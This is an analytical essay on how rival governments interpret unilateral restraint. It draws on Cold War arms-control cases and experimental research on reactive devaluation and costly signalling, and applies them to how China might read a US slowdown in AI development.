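The Soviets welcomed Kennedy's speech from the start. Khrushchev later told Harriman that it was the greatest by an American president since Roosevelt. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, he ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers within five days, and within ten the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August, though China saw it as an attempt to preserve a monopoly. According to Bunn and Holloway, private talks after Kennedy's death led both sides to restrain their military budgets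 and their production of nuclear material for weapons. The two sides also withdrew about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed these exchanges in a 1967 article, "The Kennedy Experiment", as a test of whether unilateral gestures reduce tension. He concluded that they had worked, perhaps too well, because the Soviets started offering initiatives of their own and Washington had to respond or damage the improved mood. By autumn hopes were higher than the administration liked, West Germany was objecting bitterly and an election year was near, so Kennedy's government let the process stall.

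Calling what Kennedy did an "experiment" may overstate it. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes him as familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers list the book, including a copy sent in by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, but this shows only that it reached the White House. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said more than twenty years later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. GRIT also requires initiatives to be unconditional, and Kennedy's test halt was not. The Belfer Center also objects to Etzioni's account of how the experiment ended, because he overlooked the steps that continued under President Lyndon Johnson.

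Khrushchev also knew a good deal about Kennedy by then. The two had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous October and had settled the crisis partly through a secret deal to remove American missiles from Turkey. In April 1963 the magazine editor Norman Cousins visited Khrushchev and reported back his complaint that Kennedy's response to him had been tepid. According to American University, Kennedy asked how he could convince Khrushchev of his sincerity, and Cousins suggested a speech. Khrushchev therefore received more or less what he had been asking for, and we can infer little from his reaction about how he would have read the same halt from a president he had no reason to trust.

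The goodwill did not last. Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, the Vietnam War escalated in 1965, and the unilateral steps ended.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The United States disposed of its stocks between 1970 and 1972 while American and foreign journalists looked on. In April 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. By then the Soviet government had secretly decided to build a far larger programme, which it ran in breach of the treaty for some 20 years. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places that decision between 1969 and 1971.

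Nixon acted publicly, without conditions and on schedule, much as Osgood had advised. But he gave up weapons that his own government thought had little military use, and he kept the nuclear arsenal. The renunciation was also hard to check, because reporters could watch workers destroy a known stockpile but could not rule out that a hidden laboratory had taken over the work.

Some evidence suggests that Soviet officials doubted the Americans had stopped their weapons work. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that the Americans were converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg about compulsory briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the Americans were still at work. This evidence does little to explain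 why Soviet leaders decided as they did, because Petrovsky's tour came after the decision and some of the scientists thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism.

The United States had helped to create the suspicion by running a covert operation in the late 1960s to make Moscow believe, falsely, that the Americans had a clandestine biological weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, discussed the deception in *Polyakov's Run* (2000), with a subtitle about whether US intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their biological weapons work.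 Intelligence officers may well trust a secret they think they have stolen over a public announcement, even when the announcement is true, as it was here.

Zilinskas's explanation nevertheless focuses mainly on two men in Moscow. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West. He reportedly said, though the remark may be apocryphal, that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme, was defending it against officers who thought it was pointless now that the Soviet Union had a strong nuclear force.

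Nixon's decision may have helped Smirnov's opponents, because the Americans had reached the same conclusion as they had. Some Soviet officers may have taken the renunciation at face value, as Washington would have wished. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably answered them by arguing that the Americans had lied and had moved the work to universities and private companies. Military intelligence, which often exaggerated American capabilities, would have supported him. A speculative article about new biological weapons in a US Army journal in 1970 probably also helped his case, since publication in a Soviet military journal would almost always have meant official approval.

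Zilinskas also believes that the heads of the Soviet intelligence services would have known from raw reports that the United States had disarmed, but may not have told other officials. If he is right, those officials' disbelief had less to do with Nixon's credibility than with the intelligence heads' control of the reports.

The Soviet Union may have had reasons to pursue biological weapons even if it believed Nixon had given them up. The weapons may have been partly for use against China, and American restraint would not have removed that reason for building them. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and a senior Soviet general recalled three General Staff exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Leonid Brezhnev may also have wanted a large military programme to satisfy opponents of détente. Or the government might have seen a chance to be the only one developing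 weapons its rival had abandoned. The documents remain secret, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine the motive.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–1987

In July 1985, four months after taking power, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests for the rest of the year, and asked the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The moratorium was a larger sacrifice than Kennedy's, because it covered underground tests, the only kind either side still carried out, and it idled Soviet test sites for about a year and a half.

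The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as a propaganda ploy, according to Time, which called the freeze "rather self-serving". FBIS (1986), the US government's service for monitoring foreign media, judged that Gorbachev's August 1986 extension of the freeze seemed aimed mainly at Reagan's West European and American critics. Gorbachev had already answered such charges in April, according to the National Security Archive, when he told visiting members of Congress that if this was propaganda, they should test him by accepting the offer.

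But disbelief was only part of the reason for the refusal. In the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986), a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies. An official could hold that view while trusting Gorbachev completely, so better evidence of his sincerity might not have changed the decision.

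Gorbachev's offer of inspections got more attention in Washington than several months without Soviet tests had. On 5 December 1985 he wrote to Reagan that if the United States joined the testing moratorium, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating. Time reported that the administration suddenly began listening, because Moscow had kept foreigners away from its most sensitive military sites through 25 years of arms talks. The offer was vague, and Reagan still declined to join.

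### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever happened in negotiations. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, disband them, and reduce its forces in those countries by 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. He also promised cuts along the Chinese border, according to a summary in the University of Maryland's digital archive.

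According to Bunn and Holloway, the withdrawals from Eastern Europe went further than anything NATO had asked of Moscow in 14 years of talks. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that if Gorbachev carried them out, the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe would in practice disappear.

The cuts differ most from the moratorium here, because pulling tanks out of East Germany makes it much harder for the Soviet Union to invade West Germany, while a country that stops testing can still use every weapon it has. Gorbachev also seems to have had to fight for the cuts at home. The Los Angeles Times' *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed* reported that US experts almost all believed he had won a bitter fight with his own military, whose chief of staff had just resigned, officially for his health. He probably wouldn't have picked that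 fight if the cuts were only a public relations exercise.

Many in Washington were still unconvinced. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* put Soviet forces at 5,096,000, so the cut would remove about a tenth of them and leave Moscow with more than twice as many troops as the United States. It noted that a shortage of recruits already made such a large force hard to maintain, and asked whether the cuts would fall on combat units or construction battalions. The Los Angeles Times (1988) warned that the speech would put immediate pressure on Western defence budgets, but the cuts would come later. Some officials in the incoming administration of George H. W. Bush suspected a scheme to divide NATO, according to an introduction to the Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*.

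American sceptics could therefore read Gorbachev's announcement as a sign of economic weakness or as a bid for advantage. Bush, then president-elect, said he would need a little time to review the issues. The National Security Archive believes this delay lost at least a year of arms reductions, based on Soviet documents that show Gorbachev was ready to move fast.

Opinion in the West shifted during 1989. Other Warsaw Pact governments announced cuts of their own. The Pact also published data on its forces that NATO had wanted for years, and accepted much larger reductions than NATO's in tanks and artillery. NATO then proposed limits on combat aircraft, which it had earlier refused to discuss. But in November the Berlin Wall opened, and communist governments fell across Eastern Europe without Soviet intervention. That was far stronger evidence of Moscow's intentions than tank numbers, so nobody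 can say how many sceptics the troop cuts alone would have won over. Bush cancelled a new short-range nuclear missile planned for Germany only in May 1990, after the Wall had opened.

The slow response hurt Gorbachev. Soviet generals complained that NATO had given too little in return, especially in naval forces, where its lead was largest. Many conservatives who shared their view supported the attempted coup of August 1991. Osgood's rule of continuing without a reply assumes that the government taking the steps can survive until the other side responds.

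### The nuclear withdrawals of autumn 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after the coup failed, Bush announced that the United States would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, and remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store more than 1,000 others, though a few hundred aircraft bombs would stay in Western Europe. He also took the long-range bombers off alert. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes crews at an air base in North Dakota taxiing their bombers away from the alert area the next morning. By evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert.

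Gorbachev answered on 5 October with steps that went beyond Bush's. He pledged to withdraw more than 10,000 short-range weapons to central bases and take about 500 long-range missiles off alert. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further measures in January 1992. NTI estimates that perhaps 17,000 weapons left service, the deepest nuclear reductions up to then, although the pledges were not legally binding and neither side could verify them.

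Of the successes, this one comes closest to Osgood's rules. Bush acted first and invited a response, but did not make the withdrawals depend on it. Moscow's reply was a response to a surprise. Koch reports in a 2018 policy brief on the initiatives that Moscow heard of the plan only at the most senior level, just hours before the announcement. Writing in 1998, Bunn and Holloway had found it hard to believe that the two governments had not consulted beforehand.

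Reciprocating Bush's withdrawals was also in the Soviet government's own interest. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and both presidents feared losing track of small nuclear weapons scattered across republics that might soon be independent. Moscow had already begun moving them to Russia. The coup's failure had also discredited the people most likely to resist. The Americans had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany once the Warsaw Pact had collapsed, so even a suspicious Soviet officer could see why Bush wanted these withdrawals without believing he was being generous.

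### What the successes had in common

| Act | Cost to the initiator | What the rival could check | Later steps | Relations beforehand | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's test halt, 1963 | Low | Any new atmospheric test | Several, mostly matched | Improving after Cuba | Favourable within days |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Low | Destruction of known stocks, not the absence of secret work | Treaty in 1972 | Hostile, with détente just beginning | Secret expansion |
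| Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985 | Moderate | Most underground tests, by seismometer | Several extensions | Poor | Refusal |
| Gorbachev's troop cuts, 1988 | High | Movements of tanks and troops | Many, some before any reply | Better than at any time since 1945 | Doubt, then partial matching |
| Bush's withdrawals, 1991 | Low to moderate | Bombers, but hardly any warheads | Second round in 1992 | Close to cooperative | Matched and exceeded in eight days |

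How much a leader gave up explains rivals' responses less well than signalling theory would suggest, since the two quickest favourable replies followed acts that gave up fairly little. Ease of verification doesn't explain the responses either. The rival could verify Gorbachev's moratorium much better than Bush's warhead withdrawals, yet Gorbachev repeated the moratorium for a year and a half without success. The state of the relationship fits the results best, but the evidence has a serious selection problem, because leaders tended to offer restraint, or at least the kind historians now count as successful, when relations were already improving.

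Bunn and Holloway acknowledge that by 1988 and 1991 tension had fallen far below its 1983 peak. They also believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional offers made in the 1960s after the Cuban crisis. A president who has sounded out his rival will probably announce an offer only if he expects a yes. The success rate of such offers therefore reflects how well presidents chose their moment more than how well restraint persuades an unwilling rival.

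How a rival reads restraint may depend heavily on how much mistrust already exists. Between 1953 and 1961, when US-Soviet relations were worse than in the late 1980s, Khrushchev cut his armed forces by more than two million men, over four times as many as Gorbachev promised in 1988. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as forced by the Soviet economy and insignificant in a nuclear age. When Kennedy enlarged the American missile budget and called up reserves over Berlin in 1961, Khrushchev abandoned the latest round of cuts. The comparison is imperfect because Khrushchev was also boasting about his missiles and telling the West that communism would bury capitalism, while Gorbachev's words matched his actions. Still, Khrushchev's experience is probably a better guide than 1991 for an American president considering slowing AI at a time of deep mistrust.

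Rivals have occasionally reciprocated restraint even when relations were poor. In 1983, during one such period, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov pledged not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. Gorbachev continued the Soviet moratorium on testing them, and the Reagan administration responded by testing one in 1985. But in 1986 Congress cut off money for American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, and it kept some form of this restriction until 1995. Members of Congress could vote for it without agreeing on Moscow's motives, because a single Soviet test would have ended the restriction.

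## Why observers read the same act differently

Americans who heard Gorbachev announce his troop cuts in December 1988 had the same facts but disagreed about what the cuts meant, partly because they already held different beliefs about the Soviet Union. Psychologists and political scientists have found other reasons, some of which would divide observers even if they started with the same beliefs.

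### A fixed image of the enemy

Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, studied how John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959, thought about the Soviet Union. He coded over 3,500 of Dulles's statements from more than 400 public documents, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress, using a method from Charles Osgood, the psychologist behind GRIT. Each score recorded Dulles's view of how hostile Soviet policy was, how strong the country was, how well it was doing, or whether it was good or bad overall.

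Dulles's overall opinion of the Soviets hardly changed in periods when he saw less hostility from them, though it should have improved if he was open to persuasion. When he thought they were behaving better, he also thought they were weaker and failing more. After Moscow announced in May 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles told reporters he would rather have those men on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

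An observer who holds what scholars call the inherent bad faith model takes hostile acts as proof of hostility and friendly acts as proof of weakness or trickery, so no act can improve the observer's opinion. Such an observer also sees a friendly gesture as a reason to press harder, in the belief that the other side softens only under pressure.

Holsti studied the public statements of one man, Dulles, who had reasons to word them carefully. Dulles needed Congress to pay for alliances, and saying publicly that the Soviets had turned friendly would have made that harder. He may also have been partly right, since the Soviet economy could use the labour. A correlation between how friendly and how weak he perceived the Soviets to be doesn't show that he misjudged either.

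Dulles's image of the Soviet Union wasn't completely fixed. Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* finds that he and Eisenhower changed their view of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but only in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. The remark about guard duty came that same year, so the revised view evidently did not make Dulles welcome every Soviet gesture. For a leader in AI, a three-year delay would be nearly as bad as a fixed image, because a pause of six months or a year would end long before the rival's opinion changed.

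### Offers that lose value because of who makes them

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger and their colleagues at Stanford tested it in the 1980s. They stopped pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area and described a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons, attributing the same plan to President Reagan, to a group of policy analysts or to Gorbachev. When they named Reagan, 90% of people thought the plan was either even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% for the analysts and 44% for Gorbachev.

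Compared with attributing the plan to analysts, attributing it to Reagan raised the figure by only ten points, while attributing it to Gorbachev lowered it by 36. But a pedestrian who knew little about missiles could reasonably assume that Gorbachev knew more and would not propose a plan that hurt the Soviet Union. The experiment therefore shows that the source strongly affected people's judgments, but not that they were wrong to give it so much weight.

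The group also studied a dispute at Stanford, where students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business with South Africa under apartheid. The researchers described two compromises, one that would sell some shares immediately and one that would set a deadline for selling more. Students tended to think less of whichever compromise the university was supposedly about to adopt. They might have inferred that the university had picked the one that required less of it. Ross also considered the possibility that people lose interest in a concession once they can have it and start to want the one they can't.

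Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, studied this question among people living in a conflict. In their first study, Israeli Jews read a peace plan that the Israeli government had written and liked it less when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs read a Palestinian plan, and each group liked it less when told it came from the other side.

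The second study also found that the adversary can be domestic. Jewish hawks and Arab respondents each thought that a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for the other side, but Jewish doves did not. If a US president proposed an AI slowdown, American hawks might therefore complain that the terms favoured China, while Chinese officials complained that the same terms favoured the United States.

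In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined how people interpret the terms of a proposal. Peace plans contain vague phrases, and readers fill them in according to who wrote them. A proposal for an AI freeze would contain many such phrases. A Chinese official who read that "inspectors may visit large data centres" might picture intelligence officers copying model weights if Americans had written it, but would more likely picture technicians reading electricity meters if the Chinese foreign ministry had. Detailed terms leave less to imagine, so a leader might reduce this part of the problem by specifying which rooms inspectors could enter and what they could take away.

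News of the other side's reaction also matters. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews' opinion of a concession offered by their own side depended on whether they read that the opponents had accepted or rejected it. Beijing's reply to an American proposal could similarly change what Americans think of the proposal.

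*Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) argues that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably treat an adversary's support for it as information about its value. This argument is strongest where the two sides' interests really conflict. It is weaker for an agreement that both sides need, because an adversary that likes the terms is more likely to keep them.

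### Who learns from a costly signal

In Kydd's theory, a costly signal, meaning an act that only a well-meaning state would choose, reassures anyone who understands it. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) doubted this. Their paper, *The Price of Peace*, reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least. Costly signals therefore polarized Americans, although in Kydd's theory they should have brought them closer together.

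Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of accepting evidence that fits one's outlook and looking for faults in evidence that doesn't. A hawk who hears that Iran has let in inspectors will ask about secret sites, while a dove won't, even though the question is reasonable.

Some polarization would occur even among perfectly rational people. Suppose everyone agrees that a well-meaning leader is four times as likely as a hostile one to perform a certain act. Each observer who sees the act should then multiply their odds that the leader is well-meaning by four.

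| Belief in goodwill before the act | Belief afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | +0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | +0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 |

An observer who began at 0.50 moves further than one who began at 0.10, and the gap between them widens from 0.40 to 0.49, though neither has made a mistake. An observer who began at 0.90 should move much less than the one at 0.10. If people who were already almost convinced move the most, they must think the act is stronger evidence than the sceptics do. Researchers therefore have to compare changes in odds to tell rational from motivated polarization, because changes in probability can look like bias even when observers reason correctly.

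Politicians also differ in how they judge costly signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Commitments that would be damaging for a foreign leader to break and expenses paid up front both raised the members' estimates of that leader's resolve. Some members found these signals much more credible than others did, and the differences followed their views on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. The study tested signals of resolve, not reassurance, so it doesn't show whether politicians would judge a friendly act in the same way. It suggests that the leading AI power should expect factions in Beijing to respond differently, even if all are experienced and well informed.

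### Not seeing how one's own side looks

In Jervis's spiral model, governments make the error of security-dilemma thinking, in which they overlook how threatening their own preparations look and mistake a rival's alarm for hostility.

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports survey experiments on how the Chinese and American publics see each other. The experiments found evidence in both countries of the thinking behind the security dilemma, in which people see their own country's actions as defensive and don't realize the other side finds them threatening. This thinking was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

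Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that following the usual advice to imagine the situation from the other side changed which policies people preferred, often towards escalation. The exercise gives people no new information about what the other side thinks, so they have to rely on their own assumptions. One American who imagines being a Chinese official may conclude that the official is frightened and favour a conciliatory policy, while another may conclude that the official is determined to win and favour a tougher one.

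*Putting Things in Perspective*, a working paper by Kertzer and Renshon, found in three experiments that imagining another person's position made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish about using force. People start from their own beliefs and don't move far enough away from them.

Abbe (2026), in the monograph *Perceiving a Competitor*, reviews research on cultural differences in how Americans and Chinese perceive their surroundings and each other's point of view, and warns US policymakers against mirror imaging, the assumption that a foreigner thinks as they do. Observers in the two countries tend to make different mistakes when they take the other's perspective, and those mistakes can make a conflict worse. An American negotiator who corrects for typical American errors may still misjudge how a Chinese counterpart is reasoning.

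Other experiments have had better results. Casler and Groves (2023), in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, asked Americans to take the perspective of the leader of India or China, then asked whether the United States should accept treaty limits on carbon emissions or on short-range nuclear weapons. Taking the other leader's perspective raised support for cooperation, mainly by making people feel more warmly towards the other country, and strategic calculation played little part. The results may differ because people asked about a treaty think of a shared problem, while people asked about a military rival think of an attack. If so, an American proposal on AI might be better received if it were presented as a response to a danger facing both countries than as arms control between competitors, even with identical terms.

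For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that scholars expect to reduce mutual fear: whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced the perceived threat. The last result matters most here because it means that explaining to people how mutual fear escalates does little to reduce their own. However, a short survey prompt is a weak treatment, and years of actual restraint might do more.

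Pomeroy finds in *The Damocles Delusion* that people who feel that their state is powerful rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, and perceive more threat. The evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and a large collection of texts by American officials of the Cold War. If so, China might fear the United States more as it catches up, even if it has less to fear, whereas its accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 suggested that a stronger rival would be more relaxed about the leader's motives. Americans' lead could likewise make them too ready to see threats in whatever China does.

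### Leaders, agencies and committees

Observers within the same government look at different things when they judge an adversary's intentions. *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, calls this selective attention. The book uses British and American archives to compare the judgments of leaders and intelligence agencies in three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration's view of Gorbachev.

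Leaders relied on what they already believed and on vivid information, above all their own impressions from meeting the other side's leaders. Intelligence agencies relied on the adversary's military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev partly through their meetings, while American intelligence analysts kept pointing to the Soviet arsenal. Neither group paid as much attention to costly signals as Kydd's theory predicts.

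Presidents and analysts each had good reason to rely on the evidence they did. A president can't inspect thousands of tanks but can spend two days talking to the leader who controls them. An analyst shouldn't judge a country's intentions by its leader's charm. Still, a leader who performs well may deceive the president, and the analyst may keep reporting hostile intentions as long as the tanks exist, even if those intentions have changed.

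In AI, this division could affect how rivals read a pause in which the leader keeps its chips and staff visibly ready, which is the best answer to the weakness reading. An intelligence agency that counts chips would report that American capability was unchanged and might see no restraint worth mentioning. To persuade China's analysts, the United States would have to reduce something they can count, while persuading Xi Jinping might depend more on what an American president told him in private. Yarhi-Milo studied only British and American observers, though, so information may reach Chinese leaders differently.

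Leaders also discuss such judgments with advisers, but this may not correct their errors. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) found across three large experiments that groups were just as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation and to two other biases that favour hawkish choices. Having one person in charge or a diverse membership made little difference.

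*Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed it less when new information arrived. A committee in Beijing that settled early on an explanation for an American slowdown might therefore keep that explanation through several later American steps. The leading power has a reason to brief its rival before the public announcement, when no committee has yet taken a position.

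Rivals may also read restraint less favourably when they have to judge it quickly. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found in *Shooting from the Hip* that quick, intuitive judgment favours retaliation and the deterrence model, in which standing firm prevents challenges, while careful thought favours diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment under time pressure and Cold War texts by American officials. Osgood's advice to keep a friendly step secret until its announcement could therefore backfire, because a surprised rival has to respond quickly and may respond with suspicion for that reason alone.

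### Hawks and doves as senders

According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China, because nobody could accuse a lifelong anti-communist of being soft. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), using survey experiments in which Americans judged a president who made peace overtures to a foreign rival. Hawkish presidents had an advantage whether the overture succeeded or failed. People were more confident that conciliation was a good policy when a hawk pursued it, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate.

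These were Americans judging an American president, so the results describe how restraint looks at home. A foreign rival may reason that a hawk would slow AI only if the danger were real, and so treat the slowdown as strong evidence of danger. But it may also remember more hostile acts by the hawk and suspect that the slowdown is another. Using the numbers from the table, a rival that gave a hawk a 0.10 chance of goodwill would need to see an act 36 times more likely from a well-meaning leader than from a hostile one to raise that chance to 0.80. For a dove who began at 0.50, the act would need to be only four times more likely.

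The hawk's advantage at home might still help abroad. If American voters trust a hawk's reasons for slowing down, Congress is less likely to reverse the decision, and Chinese officials have less reason to expect it to collapse within a year. They could therefore find the hawk's promise more credible even if they are more suspicious of the hawk's motives.

### When suspicion is reasonable

A rival may have good reasons to be suspicious, though much of this research treats suspicion as an error. The observer in the table who started at 0.02 and ended at 0.08 would publicly dismiss the leader's gesture without making any mistake in reasoning.

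The source of an offer can also be evidence of its value. A Chinese official who has watched the United States restrict chip sales for years may think an American freeze proposal is worse for China than the same text from Switzerland would be, because the Americans wrote the terms and know more about their own laboratories than the official does. In this case, reactive devaluation is ordinary caution about a deal with a better-informed party.

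People can also reasonably disagree about the strength of evidence. An official who knows how easily a laboratory could hide a training run will learn less from an announced pause than one who doesn't. That official's doubts may look like motivated scepticism when they come from technical knowledge.

But the Bayesian defence doesn't justify every pattern of suspicion. Suppose a Chinese official puts the chance that American leaders are hostile at 0.80, and the chance that they will agree to a pause at 0.25. If a refusal would raise the official's suspicion to 0.85, a pause must lower it to 0.65, because the average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances, must equal the official's current belief. No prior can justify becoming more suspicious either way. Someone who follows the bad faith model strictly may make this mistake. Dulles's pattern only comes close to it, since he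 could consistently keep the same view of Soviet motives while lowering his estimate of Soviet strength.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that people are more suspicious than they should be. The overly pessimistic players in Yoder and Haynes's game knew the odds, so unusual priors don't explain their pessimism. They also had no history with each other and no national interests to defend. Real rivals have both, which could increase the bias or simply give them better reasons for distrust.

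### What an experiment would have to vary

None of these experiments tested how people interpret restraint by a country that leads in AI. They covered arms cuts, peace plans, the Iran deal and general perceptions of threat. The experiments in China come closest because they involve the relevant rival, but their participants did not judge a leader that gives up part of a technological lead.

An experiment that only attributed the same AI pause to different countries would repeat the weakness of the Stanford study. If Chinese respondents trusted a Chinese pause more than an American one, the reason might be bias or what they already believed about the two governments. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would first have to ask respondents about each government's motives, preferably some days before describing the pause, so that people didn't just repeat their first answer. They would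 then measure how far respondents' odds on those motives changed after they read about the pause.

Respondents who thought one government could fake a pause more easily than the other might not change their odds equally for both. The researchers would therefore need to ask how likely a hostile government in each country would be to pause, and how likely a well-meaning one would be. Someone who gives the same answers for both countries but updates less for the American pause is treating equal evidence unequally, which a difference in prior beliefs can't explain.

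An experiment has to vary the size of the sacrifice separately from the identity of the leader. Mattes and Weeks did this in two later experiments, in April and May 2021, with a scenario about Russian and American forces in the Arctic. American adults read that a Russian leader was withdrawing troops. Mattes and Weeks randomly varied whether he was a hawk or a dove and how many bases he closed. An AI version could have the leading power give up either a tenth or seven tenths of its lead. If respondents learned nothing more from the larger sacrifice, the result would count against Kydd's theory, whatever their priors were.

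Researchers should also include unfriendly acts. An observer who divides the odds of goodwill by four after new export controls, but multiplies them by only 1.5 after a pause of equal weight, may be biased. Equal weight is hard to establish, and the fairest standard is again the respondents' own estimates of what each kind of government would do.

A simpler test would vary the order in which respondents read about events. Half could read about an American pause and then chip restrictions, and the other half the reverse, with both events on the same date. A Bayesian would end with the same belief in either order. If those who read about the pause first trusted the United States more at the end, first impressions would be affecting their trust more than the evidence justifies, as Wayne and colleagues found in groups.

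Researchers could separate doubts about a freeze proposal's terms from doubts about its sender by asking respondents two questions: how good the agreement would be for China if everyone kept it, and how likely the United States is to keep it. Giving every respondent an independent assessment of the terms would leave them less reason to infer the terms' quality from who wrote them. If Chinese respondents still gave a lower rating on the first question when told that Americans had written the proposal, that would be good evidence of reactive devaluation.

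Such a study is feasible in China, where Myrick and Wang ran a survey experiment for *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* on how American polarization affects Chinese attitudes to foreign policy. They ran it because the common belief that a divided United States emboldens its rivals rested on untested assumptions. Researchers could adapt the experiment to AI by telling some respondents that Americans were united behind a slowdown and others that Americans were divided over it, then comparing how much each group expected Washington to give way on other issues.

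Ordinary citizens don't make China's AI policy, but they may resemble the people who do more than political scientists have assumed. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and found that scholars exaggerate the differences in how the two make decisions. Chinese respondents may also be guarded with pollsters. That would distort how much they say they trust the United States, but if every group was equally cautious, it would have much less effect on the difference between groups that read different versions of the same story.

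## What Chinese officials, scholars and media say about Western AI safety proposals

Nobody has yet run an experiment on how Chinese observers interpret Western restraint in AI, so the best evidence is what they have published. Between March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause, and August 2026, many of them accused Americans of trying to preserve a technological lead. Most accusations were about chip controls, closed models and bans on foreign users. Proposals to slow down drew more varied replies, including some support.

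### How much weight a Chinese source carries

Chinese sources differ in how closely they reflect government policy and in whom they address.

| Source | Authority | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and government documents | Highest; ministries and companies treat them as guidance | Chinese officials and companies, foreign governments |
| Ambassadors and ministry spokespeople | Official, but they repeat agreed positions | Foreign governments and journalists |
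| Party and ministry newspapers | Editors follow the party line, though a signed comment may be one writer's view | Officials; foreigners, in English editions |
| Global Times, a tabloid that People's Daily owns | Weak guide to policy, and more combative than its parent | Nationalist readers; foreigners, in English |
| University and think-tank researchers | Cannot commit the government, but some advise it | Officials, other experts |
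| Technology media and WeChat accounts | None, though they must satisfy censors | Engineers, investors, students |

Chinese researchers' views deserve more weight than an American reader might give them. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that senior academics often have a stronger voice in policy in China than in the United States. They sit on government advisory bodies, while Chinese executives are less eager or able to shape public debate.

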